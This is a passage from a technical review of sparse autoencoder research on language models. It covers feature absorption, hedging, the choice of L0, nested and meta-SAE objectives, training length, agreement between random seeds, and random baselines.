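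Gemma Scope 2 allows much wider comparisons. At four layers of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million features, at target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. On the release page *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the Google team generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features over one million. All these SAEs use Matryoshka training, so they cannot show how widening affects an ordinary SAE. The team repeated training with different random seeds for only one combination of width and L0 in each set. At the other widths, it is therefore hard to tell whether a concept's feature is missing because of the dictionary's size or by chance.

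## First-letter features and the gaps that appear in wider dictionaries

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the broad feature stays in the dictionary and misses only some of its cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption using the first letter of a word, which can be labeled exactly. "Short" starts with S, so a starts-with-S feature that doesn't fire on it has clearly missed a case.

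The team mainly used Gemma 2 2B and prompted it for a word's first letter. Each prompt gives examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ends with a new word, whose first letter the model has to supply. The team recorded the activations at the new word, trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words, and tested the probes on the rest.

For each letter, they then picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. One feature, or at most a few, clearly stood out from the thousands of others. Choosing the feature with a probe that could use only one feature gave nearly the same results. The failures here are therefore unlikely to come from picking the wrong feature, which explained most of the poor results for label-matched features in AxBench.

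None of the public Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, matched the probes. The letter features had high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. Mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter. The feature for Z did best at the lowest L0 tested, while those for other letters did best at around 30 to 50.

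### A feature for S that misses "short"

In one SAE with 16,000 features at layer 3, feature 6510 detects words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It activates on most such words but not on "short", even though a probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, activates instead.

Feature 1085 also carries the information about the letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times feature 6510's usual activation, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

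Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by setting features to zero and measuring how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by well under 0.5. When they first deleted the probe's direction from feature 1085, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the part of the feature that means "starts with S", which the feature's label would not include.

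The top examples for feature 6510 don't show this failure, which the team named absorption. Absorption also makes editing unreliable. When the team switched off the feature for a word's real first letter and switched on the feature for another letter, some words changed completely and others not at all. Edits worked better with 16,000 features than with 65,000.

### Measuring the absorption rate

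A letter feature may miss a word because it has split into two useful features, rather than because of absorption. In one SAE, for example, one feature responds to lowercase l and another to capital L. The team therefore first collected all the main features for a letter, adding another whenever it raised a probe's F1 by more than 0.03.

They then looked for words on which none of these features was active but the letter probe was correct. A word counted as absorbed if one other feature had the largest effect on the model's answer, leading the next by at least 1.0, and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

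The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with lower L0. Using SAEBench's version of this test, Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40. BatchTopK is the variant of TopK that applies its limit across a batch of tokens.

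The original measure probably underestimates the problem. It leaves out words where several features share the missing information and words where the main feature is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so removing features at the word has little effect.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

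Suppose a parent concept, such as "starts with S", is present on 10% of tokens, and a child concept, such as "the word short", on 2%. The child never occurs without the parent. If each concept has its own feature, the SAE uses an average of 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 active features per token for these two concepts.

Under full absorption, the child's feature represents both concepts, and the parent's feature fires only on the 8% of tokens where the parent occurs alone. The SAE uses 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 active features per token on average. Its reconstruction is identical, but the parent feature's recall has fallen from 100% to 80%.

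A wider dictionary can allow more absorption, which further reduces the number of active features. If it has features for five separate children, each present on 1% of tokens, and all five absorb the parent feature, the average number of active features per token falls from 0.15 to 0.10. The parent feature's recall drops to 50%, while its precision remains perfect.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this for an L1 penalty. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the parent and child, and let $\delta$ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. They consider these weights:

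| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

When both concepts are present, the activation is $p + c$. The parent feature then has the value $1-\delta$ and the child feature has the value 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The average L1 penalty in the example is proportional to

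$$0.08 + 0.02\,(2-\delta) = 0.12 - 0.02\,\delta$$

More absorption therefore always lowers the loss. In the proof, the child's decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ increases, whereas SAEs usually fix its length at 1 or penalise it. After correcting for this, absorption still lowers the loss, but by less. On tokens with both concepts, the penalty becomes $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the average penalty falls from 0.12 to 0.108.

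If the penalty instead counts active features, absorption lowers it only when the parent feature switches off completely, because both features are still active under partial absorption. With TopK, full absorption lets another feature be active in the parent's place, which can improve the reconstruction. Absorption also appeared in a small test with BatchTopK.

Too little training is an unlikely cause. In another of the team's experiments, an SAE with four features trained on 100 million activations from data containing only four concepts. It recovered all four when they were independent. When one concept became a child of another, the parent's feature stopped responding in the one-fifth of the parent's cases that included the child. The parent had a clear direction of its own, unlike the variation in the theorem on reasoning cues.

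Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, its feature activated at 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical token with both concepts, and did not activate when the parent was weaker. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature fell to 0.67 on tokens with both. Some absorption can therefore occur without a strict hierarchy.

### Which pairs of features can coexist

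The proof compares dictionaries only within one family of weights, so it does not show that full absorption is the best of all dictionaries. In the example with two concepts, however, no exact reconstruction has a lower L1 penalty than full absorption if decoder directions have length 1 and the decoder bias is zero. Under those conditions, the feature values in an exact reconstruction must add up to at least the length of the activation, which is 1 for the parent alone and $\sqrt{2}$ for both concepts. Full absorption reaches both minimums. A language model has far more combinations of concepts than an SAE has features, so this argument does not identify the best dictionary for a language model.

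Dorrell gives a more general condition, which even a local optimum must satisfy. For a pair of features $a$ and $b$, let $\theta$ be the angle between their decoder directions and $m_b$ the average value of $b$. If each feature is inactive on some inputs, the condition requires

$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\,\min_{f_a=0}\frac{f_b-m_b}{m_b},\;\; \max_{f_a=0}\frac{f_b-m_b}{m_b}\right]$$

where the minimum and maximum are over inputs on which $a$ is inactive. Let $a$ be the parent's feature and $b$ the child's. Without absorption, the child's feature is always zero when the parent's is inactive, so both ends of the range are −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, meaning that the two features must point in the same direction. Separate features for perpendicular concepts fail this test, so a small change to them can always lower the loss.

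With full absorption, the child's feature is active on some inputs where the parent's is not. The range now runs from −1 to 49 and contains the required value of −0.71. The condition also holds with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Absorption makes the pair stable by turning the parent and child into two features that are never active together.

Dorrell checked 3,700 sufficiently active features in an SAE for GPT-2 small, or about 14 million ordered pairs, and found no violations of the condition on English web text. In one violation on French Wikipedia, a feature for French loanwords was active whenever a grammatical feature for words such as "as" or "like" was. The condition is necessary but not sufficient.

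### Hedging in dictionaries that are too narrow

A narrower dictionary can prevent absorption because the child no longer has its own feature, but the parent's feature then tends to include part of the child's direction. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this feature hedging and traces it to the reconstruction error.

The same example shows the cause. Suppose that the SAE has only one feature and uses the same direction to encode and decode. If the feature represents the parent perfectly, the average squared error is 0.02 per token, because the child's part is missing on 2% of tokens. The best direction is the leading eigenvector of this matrix, which holds the average squared amounts of the parent and child and the average of their product:

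$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.02 \\ 0.02 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

In that direction, the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's, and the error falls to about 0.015. This agrees with an experiment by Chanin and colleagues in which the child was also present in a fifth of the parent's cases. Their trained SAE mixed in a child component about a quarter as large as the parent's.

The effect on isolation depends on how the concepts are related:

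| Relation | What the feature mixes in | Effect of a strong L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | None needed |
| Child occurs only with parent | Some of the child | Does not prevent hedging |
| Positive correlation | Some of the other concept | Can prevent hedging |
| Negative correlation | A negative amount of the other concept | Does not prevent hedging |

In a strict hierarchy, the feature is still active on exactly the right tokens, so precision and recall are unaffected. However, its values are higher when the child concept is present, and steering with it adds some of the child. With a positive correlation, the other concept can occur alone and activate the feature, which produces false positives, though a strong L1 penalty discourages them. With a negative correlation, the other concept reduces the feature's value when both are present, which can cause misses.

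The team looked for hedging in real SAEs by training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 250 million tokens, adding 64 features, and training for another 250 million. They compared each extended SAE with one that had the same training but no new features. If an old feature had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose the part that a new feature now represents. They measured this change and subtracted the movement expected along 64 random directions.

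Hedging was much greater in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, but remained above zero even at 65,536. Part of this decline with width may come from the method. Adding 64 features enlarges a 128-feature dictionary by half but a 65,536-feature dictionary by only 0.1%, so a much smaller share of the old features in the wide dictionary is likely to be related to a new one.

In one case, the new feature responded to links to CSS files, which control a web page's appearance. The old feature that changed most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links. Hedging would produce this kind of change, since the old feature had apparently included part of the CSS concept.

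Widening the dictionary can therefore replace one error with another. If a child concept lacks its own feature, the reconstruction error favours mixing the child into the parent's feature. Once the child has its own feature, the sparsity penalty favours a gap in the parent's. Dorrell's analysis supports both claims. An optimal dictionary with a "dog" feature but none for "labrador" must include part of the labrador direction in "dog", while a dictionary with both features cannot keep "dog" active on every labrador. By contrast, in the small experiments on hedging, an SAE with enough features correctly recovered concepts that were merely correlated.

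### Mixed features from the wrong L0

An SAE can have enough features and still mix concepts if too few are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with artificial activations containing 50 correlated concepts, 11 of them present on average. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 features at different values of L0. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every concept. At 18, many features were still correct but others were mixtures, and at 5 every feature was a mixture.

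At an L0 of 5, a dictionary containing the 50 correct directions had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, so training moves away from the correct dictionary when L0 is too low. In a smaller test with five concepts, lowering L0 from 2 to 1.8 was enough to make the SAE mix concepts, even when it started at the correct solution. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at the same L0, as most papers do, could therefore favour the one with worse features.

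An SAE that started with an L0 of 2 and gradually moved up to the correct value of 11 still had many incorrect features after another 5,000 steps at 11. An SAE that started at 20 and moved down to 11 recovered the concepts.

Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a real model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right L0 indirectly. Features that mix the same concepts have similar decoder directions, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions should be lowest near the right L0, as it was in their artificial data. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 probing tasks also peaked near 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. At one layer of Gemma, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so this measure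 is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one.

An L0 of 200 is well above the range of 25 to 100 where single first-letter features did best. The two results are compatible because the later Gemma experiments measured probes on up to 16 features, and such a probe can combine features that are each too broad or too mixed to isolate a concept. A low L0 can also give a single feature high precision even if its direction is mixed, because the feature is active only when it strongly matches the activation.

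One value of L0 may not suit every feature. At an L0 of 750, the distribution of projections onto decoder directions suggested that some features had become cleaner while others mixed more concepts. This fits the difference between Z and the other letters. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0. In the artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs also ended up close to the correct L0 across a wide range of penalty strengths.

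### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs try to remove the advantage of absorption without making the dictionary smaller. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all the nested dictionaries:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes. Bussmann and colleagues used five sizes from 2,048 to 65,536 for Gemma 2 2B. They also included a term that revives dead features.

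In the example of a parent and child, suppose that the inner dictionary contains only the parent's feature, while the full dictionary contains both. The inner dictionary's error then depends on what the parent's feature does:

| Parent's feature | Squared error of the inner dictionary | Active features in the full dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive when the child is present (absorption) | 0.040 | 0.10 |
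| Represents exactly the parent | 0.020 | 0.12 |
| Includes some of the child (hedging) | 0.015 | 0.12 |

In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption still reduces the number of active features in the full dictionary, but it doubles the inner dictionary's error. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. It used an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. Since width, data and L0 were the same, the training objective accounts for most of the improvement.

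Dictionaries for a model trained on children's stories show a similar gap. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a general feature without gaps and a separate one for "Lily".

The drawbacks include about 50% more training time and slightly lower explained variance. The nested loss also cannot prevent absorption if the parent and child features enter at the same dictionary size, because every reconstruction then contains either both or neither.

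The table also shows that the inner error is lowest when the parent's feature hedges. In their hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues confirm that small inner dictionaries hedge and propose giving each dictionary size its own weight in the loss. Hedging adds part of the child to the parent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts part of it, so the right weights can make the two effects cancel. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect features.

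For Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved probing and reduced feature splitting compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption stayed low. The two unreliable measures of concept removal disagreed about the best weights. The paper also shows that one weight per dictionary cannot always cancel both errors for every parent and child.

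### A penalty on features made from shared parts

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, changes the objective in a different way. While the main SAE trains, a second, much smaller SAE learns to reconstruct its decoder directions. This uses the same idea as the second SAE that divided an Einstein feature into science, Germany and other parts, but here the result affects training. The main SAE incurs a penalty for each decoder direction $w_i$ that the second SAE reconstructs well:

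$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i-\hat{w}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is the second SAE's reconstruction, $n$ is the number of features in the main SAE, and $\sigma$ sets how close the reconstruction must be to count. The penalty might discourage absorption, because features that have absorbed the same parent share its direction, which the second SAE could learn. But Levinson did not measure absorption or recall.

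The main test used an SAE with 20,480 features for GPT-2 large. The average strength of correlation between its features' activity was 7.5% lower than in an SAE trained without the penalty. The penalty also raised the score for automated descriptions from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it increased the squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. A penalty about three times as strong increased the correlations instead and raised the error by 13% to 20%.

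The 7.5% reduction may be too high. The average correlation was 0.00227 in the comparison SAE, but about 0.00215 in four other SAEs trained without the penalty. Compared with those four, the reduction would be about 2%, unless Levinson measured them differently. Descriptions also improved unevenly, with only 51.6% of matched features scoring higher. In Gemma 2 9B, one tested setting clearly improved the scores, but those SAEs had not finished training.

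Some individual features did become more specific. In Gemma, a feature for "cookies" that covered both food and web tracking was replaced by one for food and two for the web. In GPT-2, a feature for "too" was replaced by one for excess, as in "too hot", and one for addition, as in "me too". The descriptions of these two features scored 0.681 and 0.174, compared with 0.727 for the original. The new features separate two meanings, but neither detects "too" in general, so the penalty can also cause the kind of splitting that Matryoshka training aims to prevent.

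## What longer training changes

Absorption lowers the training loss, so longer training should not remove it. Longer training could still fix other faults, such as a feature that mixes two concepts because the SAE was trained on too few examples of each. Testing this requires SAEs of the same size that differ only in how long they are trained.

### More passes and more distinct data

A simplified case shows why new activations help more than further passes over the same ones. Suppose a feature learns its direction by averaging the activations of $n$ examples of a concept. Each example contains an amount $s$ of the concept's direction, plus unrelated content with an average squared length of $\sigma^2$. If the unrelated content varies independently, the cosine similarity between the average and the true direction is about

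$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/(n s^2)}}$$

If 63 other features of equal strength are active each time, $\sigma^2/s^2$ is 63. Six examples then give a similarity of 0.30, 63 examples give 0.71, and 1,000 give 0.97. A second pass over the same examples does not raise the similarity, because $n$ stays the same. With one example per feature, the feature memorises that example.

More examples from the same source don't always help, because whatever all the texts share stays in the average, however many there are. A feature trained only on congressional tweets can therefore keep their style, and removing it requires text from other sources.

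Extra training does not necessarily revive dead features, because under TopK a feature that is never selected gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses Gao and colleagues' extra loss term for dead features, applying it to any feature inactive for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. A feature for something that occurs once in a million tokens would count as dead for much of its training, and the extra term could pull it away from its concept.

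Gao and colleagues' rule for how many tokens a dictionary needs is also a limited guide, because it is based on when the loss stops improving, and the features can keep changing after that.

### What settles early

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a JumpReLU SAE that explained 80% of the variance in the activations after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end. At the 5% point, which is 25 million tokens in the paper's standard 500-million-token runs, most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. A nearly flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the features have finished forming.

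An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with 20 concepts present on average. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When some concepts were much rarer than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the concepts and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent.

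More data might help with rare concepts, but rarity is not the only obstacle. When all 3,200 concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered only three. How the SAE enforced sparsity evidently mattered more here than how often each concept appeared. TopK had no similar advantage on real activations.

The number of dense features also settles early, levelling off within about 100,000 steps in every billion-token run of Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment. Individual features could still have changed, since one can become sparse while another becomes dense. But if dense features were a fault that training slowly corrects, their number should have kept falling. The result may not apply to every training method, because some JumpReLU runs take about a billion tokens to become sparse.

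### Monosemanticity scores over 25 passes

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, tracked SAEs through 25 passes over Mini-ImageNet, a collection of 60,000 photographs. They trained 18 TopK and BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and L0 on activations from each of three models. DINOv3 had learned from images alone, while CLIP and BLIP2 had learned from images and text. Each photograph supplies one activation vector, so longer training meant more passes over the same vectors.

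They tracked two scores, both of which ask whether the images that activate a feature are alike. The older MonoSemanticity Score uses a separate image model, called the encoder, to measure how similar the images are. Filus and Pokuciński's own Tversky Monosemanticity Score compares the sets of SAE features that are active on each image. If these sets are $B_i$ and $B_j$, the similarity of two images is

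$$\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}$$

A feature's score is the average over pairs of images that activate it.

The scores did not rise steadily with training. For DINOv3, both scores tended to rise at first, then fall and level off. For BLIP2, the Tversky score declined from the start. For CLIP, the older score rose quickly in the TopK SAEs and then fluctuated from pass to pass.

The older score also depends heavily on the encoder. The average cosine similarity between two images is 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. When Filus and Pokuciński scored the same SAEs with each encoder, CLIP consistently gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest. Changes within one training curve are therefore more informative than differences in height between models' curves.

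The Tversky score avoids this problem but can reward correlated cues. Filus and Pokuciński give the example of a bird-wing feature, which would score well because beaks and feathers usually appear in the same pictures as wings. A feature that responded to wings on birds, insects and aeroplanes would probably score lower, despite being the better wing detector. So a rise or fall in this score during training does not show whether isolation improved.

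### Concept detection during training

Few studies vary the amount of training and measure how well single features detect labelled concepts. Chanin comes close, training two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 1.5 billion tokens each and running the measures from Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark on 28 checkpoints per SAE. The aim was to test the measures, on the assumption that scores on a good measure should improve as an SAE trains.

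The two concept-removal measures that Chanin advises against using got worse with training when 500 features were removed. One also declined in both BatchTopK SAEs when only ten were removed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin's test on synthetic data supports the view that these measures are faulty, but some aspects of isolation could also actually get worse. For instance, Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* describes absorption as increasing with training time.

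Probing with one feature on 113 datasets distinguished the four SAEs well throughout training. However, a checkpoint is not equivalent to a shorter run, because Chanin lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of training and the earlier checkpoints were saved before that stage. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate SAEs for each amount of data.

Chance differences between runs are another difficulty. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka designs three times each, for 300 million tokens per run. Only seven of 34 measures, including probing with one or five features on the 113 datasets, clearly distinguished the designs. On several others, a different design scored best with each of the three random seeds. With only one run per amount of training, researchers could easily mistake such noise for an effect of training.

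### Agreement between random seeds

If an SAE finds the model's own units, SAEs that start from different random weights should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open model, by training two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched each feature with a counterpart in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

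Only 42% of the features were shared between training runs, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When nine SAEs were trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. One unmatched feature responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A feature can therefore have a high-scoring description even if other runs don't find it.

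Longer training increased the overlap, while a wider dictionary or a higher L0 reduced it. Earlier work had found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, although changing the seed also changed the training text. Paulo and Belrose note that the earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. In their own experiments, they also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK.

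Gerasimov and colleagues examined more closely how the amount of training affects features. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each, trained on a billion tokens of GPT-2 activations. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a similar decoder direction. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

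They then varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and kept everything else fixed. The share of unstable features fell early on and levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising, but at a slowing rate. At 10 billion tokens, the average feature is active about 39 million times during training, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain most of the remaining instability.

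Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect than the later increases in data. These results are for a billion tokens and the same dictionary size:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |

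Training on ten times as much data reduced the share of unstable features only from about 10% to 8%. Switching from TopK to JumpReLU removed about two thirds of the unstable features with little loss of reconstruction quality. In TopK SAEs of this size, 21.9% of features were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3.1% at layer 10, so the model's representation also affects how reproducible the features are.

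Width had no consistent effect. Quadrupling the dictionary's width reduced the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that SAEs seem to diverge with scale is therefore too general.

### Shared subspaces and spelling features

Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but together they occupy much the same subspace in different runs, so they are not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 concepts independent directions and put another 20 in a single plane. Across SAEs trained from different seeds, features for the 80 matched almost perfectly, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

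The artificial data did contain information about those 20 directions. The researchers partly recovered them by subtracting the part of each activation that the stable features explained and clustering the rest. But putting the recovered directions into the SAE and retraining its encoder did not improve reconstruction. If the correct directions do not lower the loss, there is no reason to expect longer training to move the SAE towards them.

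In GPT-2, many unstable features concern spelling. Among features with good descriptions, the word "starting" appears in 27.6% of the descriptions of unstable features and 5.2% of those of stable ones, often in reference to words that begin with certain letters. Removing a set of unstable features also worsened the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

Agreement between seeds does not show that a feature isolates a concept. The loss favours absorption whatever the starting weights, so every run can develop the same kind of gap. Each seed study also trained all its runs on the same data, so neither would detect a feature that depends on a peculiarity of that text. Training each SAE on a different sample would be a stricter test.

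### Randomly initialised language models

A language model with random weights has learned no concepts, so SAE features from a trained model should score better than features from a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens and had a language model describe 100 features from each. The model then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature.

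In many cases, especially for the larger models, the descriptions had similar AUCs whether the language model was trained or random. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the AUC fell close to chance. A random model still represents each token consistently, so an SAE can find features that detect particular tokens. Such a feature may isolate its token well, but that is not evidence of anything the model learned.

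The SAEs for the largest model had about 262,000 features and were trained on fewer than 400 tokens per feature. Undertraining could therefore have hidden a difference between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens and report similar results, which makes this less likely.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, and this did distinguish trained models from random ones. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties, while features in random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

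Agreement between seeds also distinguishes trained language models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds, but feature descriptions could still score highly. High description scores after longer SAE training are therefore weak evidence that the features reflect what the language model learned.

### Random dictionaries

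Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. One version had fixed random decoder directions. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A third version had fixed random encoder directions. All three used the same 500 million tokens as the fully trained SAEs.

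The table gives the accuracy of probes on the best single feature, averaged over five kinds of concept, at an L0 of 160. For the fixed versions, it shows the accuracy for the better of two ways of choosing the random directions.

| Model, layer and SAE type | Fully trained | Fixed decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, BatchTopK | 72.1% | 69.2% | 65.9% | 63.8% |
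| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, JumpReLU | 70.4% | 70.2% | 67.2% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19, BatchTopK | 80.6% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19, JumpReLU | 81.3% | 72.7% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16, BatchTopK | 76.6% | 70.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16, JumpReLU | 79.8% | 68.5% | 76.8% | 68.2% |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones. This conclusion fits layer 12 of Gemma better than layer 19, where the best restricted version scores 5 to 8 points lower than the fully trained one. Full training was significantly better in 21 of their 30 comparisons on this test. With only three seeds per version, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

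Autoencoders with restricted decoders are also less random than they sound, because their encoders, which determine when each feature is active, are fully trained. A soft-frozen decoder direction can also move substantially toward a concept's direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to the concept's direction.

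The fixed encoder is the fairest baseline for isolation, because training can adjust only when each random direction counts as active. Full training improves on it by 5 to 12 points. The baseline still does much better than the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the test uses labels to choose among tens of thousands of features. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it, and more if the activations vary mainly along fewer dimensions.
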